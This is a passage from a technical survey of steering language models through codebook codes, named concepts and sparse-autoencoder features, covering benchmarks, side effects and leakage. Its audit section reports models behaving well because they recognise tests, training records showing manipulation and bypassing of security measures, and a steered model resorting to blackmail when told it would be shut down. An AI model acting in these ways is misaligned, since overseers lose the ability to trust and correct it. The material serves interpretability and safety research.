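Nobody scored the texts for fluency or checked what else the codes changed. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered stories as "often incoherent", although the stories introduce the topics in mostly grammatical ways. In one story, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, and thinks about how to use the slide. This story counts as a success when steering is measured by counting topic words. The unsteered TinyStories model is very small, so without fluency scores for both versions it is hard to tell how much of the incoherence comes from steering.

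The stronger version also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in training, because a codebook normally selects eight different codes, not eight copies of one. If the codes each had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the sum of eight different codes would have length √8 ≈ 2.8, while the sum of eight copies of one code would have length 8. The edit also removes everything else the head would have contributed at that token. The rates of 75–95% show that these codes can force a topic into the text, but they are weaker evidence of what the codes do in normal use. The milder version is closer to normal use, although it still switches on codes that the codebook would not have selected.

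Tamkin and colleagues did not compare the topic codes with randomly chosen codes or with asking for the topic in the prompt. They also selected the codes by hand, so the results are weak evidence of how often a typical code would steer the model as its description suggests. They tested only topics in these experiments and left sentiment, style and logical flow to later work.

### Steering without a strength setting

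Most steering methods add a vector to the model's activations, and the user has to find a strength high enough to have an effect but not so high that the text becomes incoherent. Tamkin and colleagues see it as an advantage of codes that people can replace one with another without trying many strengths at each layer.

Some of this tuning remains, because users must still choose how many codes to change and in how many heads. The two versions of topic steering replace different numbers of a head's eight codes and give very different results. A user could also use three copies instead of eight, or switch on the football codes in only some of the eight heads that have them. These settings allow only coarse steps, and a single code in a single head is either on or off. This is a drawback for properties such as politeness or optimism, which a user may want to increase only slightly.

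Built-in units with graded strengths avoid this limitation. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models trained with sparse neurons. The researchers steered these models by choosing a neuron that responded selectively to one concept and adding a constant to it at every token. When they did this with a neuron associated with work, the model wrote much more about work in response to the prompt "Once upon a time." This method requires the user to choose the constant.

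Mixture-of-experts models also have built-in discrete units, namely their alternative MLP blocks, or experts. The researchers behind *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) forced tokens through the experts associated with a concept. For the concept of money, this made money-related words 3.6 times as likely as forcing tokens through random experts, but the model did not write about money. When they used the experts associated with clock times instead, the model did write digits:

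| Generated tokens that the researchers steered | Share of digits in the text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First token | 0.21 |
| First four tokens | 0.60 |
| Every token | 0.79 |

These shares come from 30 prompts and the first 12 tokens of each continuation. The researchers suggest that a digit in the text makes further digits more likely, whereas a money word does not have this effect on further money words. Money words could also simply be too rare to begin with for the forced route to make them common. If they had a probability of 0.1% per token under random routing, the forced route would raise it to only 0.36%, and a 12-token text would contain one about 4% of the time.

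A large change in probabilities may not visibly change the text. The state-machine experiment measured only probabilities, while the topic experiments counted words in finished texts. Word counts are cruder, but they are closer to what someone steering a model wants to know.

### How Steerling-8B amplifies and suppresses concepts

Steerling-8B applies steering with built-in units to a much larger model. Its units already have names, so a user can look up a concept instead of reading examples to find one. Each concept c has a learned vector K_c in the concept module. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale this vector to length 1, giving the direction e_c, and add it to the activation h at many layers:

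h ← h + γe_c

They do this at every layer from a chosen one onward, and at each token position only until the model has filled it in.

The strength γ needs adjusting, because some directions affect the output scores more than others. If W_y is the vector for output token y, adding e_c once just before the output would change that token's score by e_c·W_y. Madsen and colleagues find the largest such change over all tokens and set

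γ = τ / max(e_c·W_y)

where τ is the same for all concepts. With τ = 4, a concept whose largest change is 0.5 gets a strength of 8, and one whose largest change is 2 gets a strength of 2. This saves users from tuning each concept separately, but the calibration is only approximate. The model adds the vector repeatedly, and the layers in between can strengthen, weaken or redirect it.

Amplification therefore adds a vector to the layers before the module, much as ordinary steering methods do, rather than directly setting the concept's activation there. Unlike in those methods, the vector is one of the model's own parameters, not an estimate from its activations.

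To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues use a negative γ and also lower the scores of tokens associated with the concept. Subtracting the concept's full contribution would raise the scores of tokens whose vectors have a negative dot product with the concept's direction. Suppose the direction for publishing has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "journal" and −1 with the vector for "problem". Subtracting three times these products lowers the score of "journal" by 6 but raises that of "problem" by 3. In an actual test with a publishing concept, plain subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore set negative products to zero, so the subtraction affects only tokens that the concept favours.

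*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a more direct way to suppress the concept, by removing its contribution inside the module. This requires keeping the module's remainder ε fixed, because recomputing ε after the edit would restore exactly what it removed.

### How well Steerling-8B responds to steering

Nguyen used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge, as did Madsen and colleagues. The judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The researchers combined the average scores with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts at the end of pretraining and again after mid-training, a further stage of training on 150 billion tokens.

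| Test | Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen | Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Madsen and colleagues, pretrained | Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Madsen and colleagues, pretrained | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Madsen and colleagues, pretrained | Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
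| Madsen and colleagues, mid-trained | Steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Nguyen compared steering only with the unsteered model, which was unlikely to mention a random concept, so almost any working method would have beaten it. Prompting is a much better baseline, and it had the highest harmonic mean. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text.

Most of this difference in quality came from prompting improving the text. The unsteered model scored 1.108 for quality. Steering lowered that score by 0.136, and prompting raised it by 0.480. A description of the concept may have given the base model more to write about.

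After mid-training, steering achieved nearly as high a harmonic mean as prompting had on the pretrained model. It is unclear whether steering caught up with prompting, because Madsen and colleagues report no prompting score for the mid-trained model. That model had improved on every general benchmark and may also have become better at following prompts.

Averaging the concept and quality scores separately before combining them also makes steering look more reliable than it is. If half the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text scored 0 on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after it.

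In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model having been trained without added concept vectors. A named unit with a fixed place in the computation was therefore not enough to make the model steerable.

They dealt with this by adding concept vectors during parts of mid-training. They made four passes over about 400 million tokens of text, with labels showing which words expressed which concept. One extra loss trained the model to activate the concept in the module, and another trained it to give more probability to words that are unusually common in texts about the concept.

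A shorter experiment with 10 billion tokens isolates the effect of this steering training. Mid-training gave a harmonic mean of 1.088 without it and 1.189 with it. The concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139, so steering training mainly helped the model write well while being steered. Part of the gain in the concept score may come from the model using more words associated with the concept, because one of the losses directly rewards them. Results on general benchmarks hardly changed.

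Codebook models don't need such an extra stage, because their codes already switch on and off at every token during training. But Tamkin and colleagues didn't score text quality, so their results can't show whether steering with codes degrades the text less than steering with Steerling-8B's vectors.

### Steering as a replacement for safety training

Guide Labs, the model's developer, makes a larger claim in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describing concept control as "replacing thousands of safety training examples". The evidence comes from a later post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), in which the company compared two ways of preventing harmful answers to prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes requests about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The first suppresses the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer. The second records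 which concepts are active in the sentence "I cannot help with that" and copies this pattern into the model's response to a harmful prompt.

According to Guide Labs, these interventions reduced the share of prompts that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Fine-tuning a LLaMA base model of similar size on 10,000 examples had a smaller effect.

This is a substantial reduction for a base model without any safety training, but it doesn't establish that steering can replace such training. The comparison involves two different models, so the difference may not come from the method alone. The measure also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every prompt would score well but be useless. Avoiding that requires recognising which requests are harmful, which is much of what safety training teaches. Even with the interventions, more than a quarter of the harmful prompts still drew harmful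 answers. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability and that the results depend on the quality of the concepts.

### Other models built for steering

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) convert an existing language model into a concept bottleneck model instead of training one from scratch. A user steers the text by setting a concept's neuron to a high value. Sun and colleagues report that their text-generating models perform as well as ordinary ones. They also built a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users control its replies.

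The evidence is more detailed for models that classify text. ChatGPT proposes between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, and a smaller model scores how similar each text is to each concept. The language model then learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. On four datasets, the resulting classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

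To reach that accuracy, Sun and colleagues used the class labels to correct the concept scores. They assigned every concept to one class and set its score to zero for texts from other classes. Without this correction, accuracy was about 1 to 5 points below the ordinary model's. But if "good acting" is assigned to positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero for it, so the "good acting" neuron may learn to detect positive reviews in general. Changing that neuron would then have a broader effect than its name suggests.

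*Concept Layers* (2025), which proposes another design of this kind, criticises these models for being tied to particular tasks and for placing the concepts only at the last layer. An edit there can change which words the model is likely to produce but cannot affect how earlier layers process the current token. Steerling-8B's module is similarly placed, although amplifying a concept adds its vector to earlier layers.

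A fixed list of concepts also limits what people can steer. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes MANCELLE-3B, a model prepared for steering during pretraining and trained with an encoder for natural language. The researchers test it on 100 concepts excluded from all its training. They pair each concept with ten unrelated instructions, so a good reply has to express the concept and follow the instruction. The baselines include steering vectors and small fine-tuned adapters, both fitted to 144 examples per concept. This test is harder than the one for Steerling-8B, which only had to continue a piece of text without also following an instruction.

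## Steering with units found after training

To steer with a post-hoc dictionary, a user first has to find a suitable feature among thousands and then decide how strong to make it, whereas a user of Steerling-8B can look up a concept by name.

### Clamping a feature

Researchers usually clamp the feature, fixing its strength at a chosen value α for every token. With the reconstruction error added back, the later layers receive x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, where x is the original activation, fᵢ is the feature's original strength and dᵢ is its direction. Other researchers add αdᵢ to the activation, whatever the feature's original strength. The table compares the two methods for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and α = 10.

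| Activation | Strength before | After clamping | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | (10, 5) | (10, 5) |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (6, 8) | (9, 12) |
| (9, 12) | 15 | (6, 8) | (15, 20) |

In the last row, clamping weakens the feature because its natural strength was above 10. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid such reversals.

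No single value of α suits every feature, because features differ in their usual strength and in how sharply later layers respond to them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates this with a feature for hair and the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it only repeated the word "hair". In the same model, the best setting for a feature about activism was almost four times the best setting for one about crime, even after the settings were scaled to the model's activations.

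### The AxBench results

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with a range of alternatives on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features on the website Neuronpedia, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

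3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example of each from their tests on the benchmark. In the first, a model was asked how to say "good evening" in French with an alcohol feature turned up. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking, which scored 1.5. In the second, a model was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a China feature turned up, and it recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept, but it scored 0 overall because it didn't follow the instruction.

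| Method | How it steers | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned edits to activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuned low-rank adapters | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
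| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The matching feature's direction | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs on average, and the gap was wider for the larger model, which follows prompts better. The difference in means, one of the simplest steering vectors, also beat the SAEs, but less decisively, winning 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons with ties counted as half. Linear probes and several other trained directions did worse than the SAEs.

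The comparison depends heavily on the labels. The trained methods learned each concept from 144 example texts, and another language model wrote half of them to express the label. If a label misdescribes its feature, these methods still learn the concept in the label, while the SAE pushes the model toward something else. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor scores partly to inaccurate labels, since Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

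They also tried using the labelled texts, instead of Neuronpedia's matches, to pick the feature that best separated texts with each concept from texts without it. Given a random text with the concept and another without it, the chance that the first scored higher rose from about 70% to 92%. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, which suggests that a feature can recognise a concept very well and still be of little use for producing it.

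### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing input features, which mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect the tokens it writes. They first compute which 20 output tokens a feature's direction would favour most if it were passed straight to the model's last step. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token r from the list, which has probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens:

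(1 − r/V) p

The output score is the rise in this quantity over the unsteered model. V is very large, so a token near the top of the ranking has a score almost equal to its probability.

A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up slightly had no effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair feature, in layer 22, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. Few features scored high on both measures, so a researcher who picks features by reading the texts that activate them may often pick ones that cannot steer the model.

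Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to Wu and colleagues' lower scores. Relative to their own unfiltered features, the gain was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods in AxBench because they used a different judge and averaged each of the three scores across answers before taking the harmonic mean, which reduces the effect of individual zeros.

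The filter also discards concepts. A user who wants to steer toward a concept whose feature fails the test gets nothing, while prompting and fine-tuning have to handle the full list. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the score at every level of coverage, the share of concepts kept. A language-model agent, DAFI, describes what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and a judge uses these descriptions to decide whether the feature is likely to steer well. On Gemma-2-2B, the area under the curve of score against coverage was 30.5% higher with this method than with the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than with no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter, so its success on the larger model may not carry over.

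Two features can respond to similar inputs and favour similar output tokens but still act differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two transcoder features in one of Anthropic's models that both respond to the word "green" and favour green-related tokens. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue).

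Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections help to predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one feature that affected the answer to a given prompt, and had the model Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when given texts that activate the features, 0.446 when also given the tokens each feature favours, and 0.355 when given each feature's connections to later features as well. The result is preliminary because there were only ten groups, but it suggests that the usual way of labelling features helps very little in predicting which of several similar candidates will steer.

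### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the AxBench scoring but replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and they matched features to tags by how well this share predicted the tag. The match score rewards both precision and recall and corrects for how common each tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they clamped the feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575, and used cross-validation to choose a strength and score it on separate answers.

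With labels from several of the forums, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, and stayed well ahead of steering. On the concept score alone, clamping nearly matched prompting, so most of the remaining gap came from worse answers rather than from failing to bring up the topic.

Tuning the steering strength does not seem to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied their own procedure to 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Features selected by matching tags did better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, and leaving out the output score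 made only a modest difference. Much of the SAEs' earlier failure thus seems to have come from poor labels and poor selection of features, rather than from the features themselves.

This doesn't show that a typical feature steers as well as LoRA, because the method keeps only the best matches, mostly for popular topics, and the LoRA score comes from a different and probably harder set of concepts. LoRA might also have improved with simpler labels, as prompting did. The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B with another set of SAEs. However, the judge sometimes missed successes. For example, a feature labelled "cavalry" made the model answer a question about a chicken by writing about a hungry horse, but the judge gave it no points for the concept.

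### Steering with many features at once

Because SAEs often split a concept among several features, some methods build a steering vector from hundreds of features. They rank features by how differently they behave on texts with and without the desired property, then combine the top k. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that raising k from 100 to 1,500 improved steering at first, but then stopped helping or made it worse. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

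Their remedy is to add features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar features. This usually helped a little. In tests of making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic, it raised one method's success rate from 80.8% to 85.3%. The rate was 67.9% with a plain difference in means and 62.8% without steering. The corresponding method on Gemma-2-2B did not improve.

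Even before this change, all four SAE methods beat the plain difference in means in five of six combinations of model and task, a better result than in AxBench. But the study didn't compare them with prompting. A vector made from a hundred or more features also loses much of the appeal of SAE steering, because nobody can say in a phrase what the intervention does.

### Side effects

In AxBench, answers followed the instruction less well as steering strength increased, whichever steering method was used. Wu and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings, including a 2024 study of social bias features by Durmus and colleagues. Duan cites a similar 2024 result by O'Brien and colleagues, in which steering a model's refusals with SAE features improved its safety behaviour but degraded unrelated capabilities.

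*CorrSteer* (2025) steers with features whose activity correlates with correct answers and compares this with fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B. It counts how many answers steering corrects and how many it makes wrong. The side-effect ratio is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong.

| Test | Method | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net gain | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
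| MMLU | Steering | 182 | 697 | 515 | 0.21 |
| MMLU | Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 508 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | Steering | 40 | 51 | 11 | 0.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | Fine-tuning | 357 | 418 | 61 | 0.46 |

On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, steering achieved the same net gain as fine-tuning while changing a third as many answers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, almost half of its changes were for the worse. The share of harmful changes was also higher on tasks that need longer answers, where the effects of steering build up from token to token. These figures measure harm only on the task the researchers were trying to improve, not to the model's other abilities.

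Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, for unintended effects inside the model. One measure, stability, is how consistently a feature pushes the model's output scores in the same direction across texts. For example, if its effects on two texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each effect has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that average. The other measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

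Both measures could be partly predicted without steering the model, from properties such as how many other features point in similar directions and how many output tokens the feature affects directly. Choosing features by these predictions made effects more stable and reduced collateral spread in GPT-2. It improved only stability in Pythia-70M and only spread in Llama-3.1-8B, and the benefit in Gemma-2-2B was small. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so a practitioner would have to fit the predictions again for each model. Duan steered at a strength of 1, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen needed 100 or more to change what a larger model wrote, and side effects might be quite different at such strengths.

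### Using codes to decide where to steer

Discrete codes can also help with steering when they are not themselves the thing that researchers change. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, use a post-hoc codebook to find the attention heads most relevant to a behaviour such as truthfulness. For each head, they proceed as follows:

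1. They collect the head's activations for truthful and untruthful answers and train a small vector-quantized autoencoder on them. It compresses each activation, cuts the result into eight segments, and replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 codes. An extra loss pulls together answers of the same kind.
2. They train one small network to predict the code sequences of truthful answers and another to predict those of untruthful ones.
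3. They score a new answer by log p₊ − log p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to its codes.
4. They rate the head by the chance that a random truthful answer scores higher than a random untruthful one.

The 48 highest-rated heads then receive a steering vector, the average activation for truthful answers minus the average for untruthful ones. The codes affect this vector only by making it somewhat stronger for higher-rated heads. An older method, inference-time intervention (ITI), uses the same kind of vector but selects heads with linear probes. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the true answer the highest probability on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

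| Model | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

Zhan and colleagues report improvements of up to 81.5% over ITI. That figure comes from the last row, where ITI had made the model much worse. Compared with no steering, their method gained 4.2 percentage points on that model and an average of 6.7 across all seven models in this test.

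The choice of heads matters. Steering all 1,024 heads of Llama2-7B-Chat at equal strength lowered accuracy to 17.8%, well below the unsteered model. Steering REAL's 48 heads at equal strength gave almost the same result as weighting them by their ratings, so most of the improvement over ITI came from picking better heads. It is less clear that discreteness was responsible, because ITI's probes differ from REAL's procedure in several other ways. A continuous autoencoder with the same extra loss might have found equally good heads.

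Codes and SAE features can also work together. When a text contradicts what a model learned in training, a method called SpARE uses SAE features to steer the model toward either the text or its own knowledge. Zhan and colleagues used their codebooks to choose which layers to steer and kept SpARE's way of computing the vectors. On one dataset, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 49.3% when steered toward its own knowledge, and from 77.7% to 80.2% when steered toward the text. The extra training time is moderate, at about three minutes per layer or 50 seconds per head. Training all 1,024 heads one after another takes 14 hours.

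### Features in model audits

Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and doubt its value in finished products, but they see a use for it in research, where a successful edit can confirm a feature's label. Anthropic's audits of its own models are the best-documented practical example. The company publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the first to use tools of this kind.

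One worry in that audit was that the model might behave well only because it recognised the tests. *tim hua's shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers found that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often during post-training, and then steered the model along them. If a model behaves worse with such features turned down, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But the edit could also have disturbed something else, so the side effects of steering matter for audits as well as for products.

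In February 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features among the experimental tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, it used them to search records of Claude Mythos Preview's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automated process flagged records in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%. These included cases of manipulation, of bypassing security measures, and of breaking rules while features associated with guilt were active. This threshold always flags some records, even if the model behaves perfectly, so it can only identify records for people to check.

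The auditors also used emotion vectors, which are directions associated with particular emotions, and a model trained to describe activations in words. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic did not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. This makes it harder to tell whether the model's internal states resembled emotions that drove its behaviour or merely reflected its situation.

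Goel and colleagues show that the effect of steering can depend heavily on which feature is chosen. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers amplified several desperation-related features with similar descriptions. Only one made the model resort to blackmail, and it was also the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting out of desperation rather than discussing it. An auditor who had tried only one of the others could easily have concluded that desperation played no role in the model's behaviour.

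## Checking whether control through a unit can be relied on

If a developer relies on a unit to keep a model from giving certain advice, changing the unit has to change the behaviour every time, including on untested inputs, and the model must not have another route for the same information. A clear label and a good average steering score are therefore not enough.

### Ways around a codebook

The codebooks in Tamkin and colleagues' models limit what each attention head or MLP block writes, but they leave the residual stream itself unrestricted. One codebook with k = 8 passes on at most 91 bits per token. The 410-million-parameter model has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so together they can pass on

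24 × 16 × 91 = 34,944 bits per token

A full vector in the residual stream holds 16,384 bits, so by the twelfth layer the heads' combined capacity is larger than that of the whole stream. These are upper limits, and different heads probably repeat much of each other's information. Still, the codebooks as a group restrict the model much less than the figure of 91 bits suggests. In the models used for topic steering, the MLP blocks also write to the stream without codebooks, and the token's starting vector enters it unrestricted.

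Switching off a code therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information it carries. Other layers may hold the same information, as they did in the state-machine model. A language model could also infer a topic again from the prompt. Switching off the football codes, for example, still leaves words such as "goal" for the MLP blocks to use.

Tamkin and colleagues' topic experiments show that switching codes on is enough to bring up a topic. To test whether the model depends on those codes, a researcher would start with a text about football, switch the football codes off, and count how often the model stays on the subject. The researcher should compare this with switching off other codes that are about equally common in the same heads, since any large disturbance might make the model leave the subject.

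The effect of removing a code also depends on how it is removed. Suppose k = 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the codebook contains (1, 0) and the near-duplicate (0.96, 0.28). If the researcher bans the first code, the codebook selects the second, and 96% of the original signal remains. Leaving the first code's place empty avoids this problem but gives the later layers an input they never received in training. Trying both methods would be sensible.

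Removing some codes may have no effect because the model doesn't use them. Tamkin and colleagues found attention codes that respond to all states beginning with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states are otherwise unrelated. They suggest that such a code might help a later layer identify the state, or might be a by-product with no function.

### Extra information in concept scores

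A unit can also carry more information than its label suggests. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottlenecks. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these features covers. During training, the model may learn to encode the spread in the exact value of the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the information about spread.

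One of their test tasks shows how this works. The model has to answer yes if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose it learns these scores for the first concept:

| Concepts present | Correct answer | Score for the first concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0.1 |
| Only the second | Yes | 0.4 |
| The first, with or without the second | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score identifies the first concept perfectly. With a threshold of 0.25, it gives the answer to the whole task, so the model can answer without using the second concept. If only the second concept is present and a person corrects the first score from 0.4 to its true value of 0, the model's answer changes from a correct yes to an incorrect no.

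Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage as

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

where y is the answer, c the true concept and ĉ the model's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept or score reduces it. If each concept in the example is present half the time, independently of the other, the true first concept removes 38% of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 0.62.

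High accuracy does not show that control through a concept is reliable. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model still answered perfectly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The model that got worse had been trained with a tenth as much weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Across eight datasets, models with more leakage tended to do worse after such corrections, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

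Training the concept scores before the model sees the task is not enough to prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to give the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using only images of other digits. A second network then had to tell from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were absent from every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

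This happens because the probability depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability, so the probabilities preserve some of the differences between the other digits. The later network can use these differences for the second task even if the first network was never trained to solve it.

### How far on-or-off units prevent leakage

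An on-or-off unit can't carry hidden information in small differences of strength. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested classifiers on data whose concepts were designed to be uninformative about the answer. Accuracy was high when the classifier received graded concept scores but fell to about 50% with only on-or-off values.

But a group of on-or-off units can still carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and labelling each image by the side it fell on. They then trained networks to tell odd from even digits using either on-or-off values or graded scores for these concepts. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

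| Number of random concepts | On-or-off values | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each boundary gives a little information about where an image lies, and many boundaries together narrow down its position. Codebooks divide up activations in a similar way. A codebook prefers code c₁ to code c₂ if the activation a is more similar to it, which means that

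a · (c₁/|c₁| − c₂/|c₂|) > 0

Selecting a code also tests which side of a boundary an activation falls on, so the selected codes give information about the activation's position whether or not each code has a sensible label.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information about the answer that graded scores contain but on-or-off values don't. By that definition, on-or-off units can't leak, even if a hundred meaningless ones together reveal the answer. Parisini and colleagues also treat on-or-off bottlenecks as free of leakage, but only if the concepts are trained separately from the task. Codebook features are trained with the rest of the model to predict the next token, without concept labels. Their discreteness therefore removes one way to carry extra information but doesn't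 guarantee that a label given afterwards is complete.

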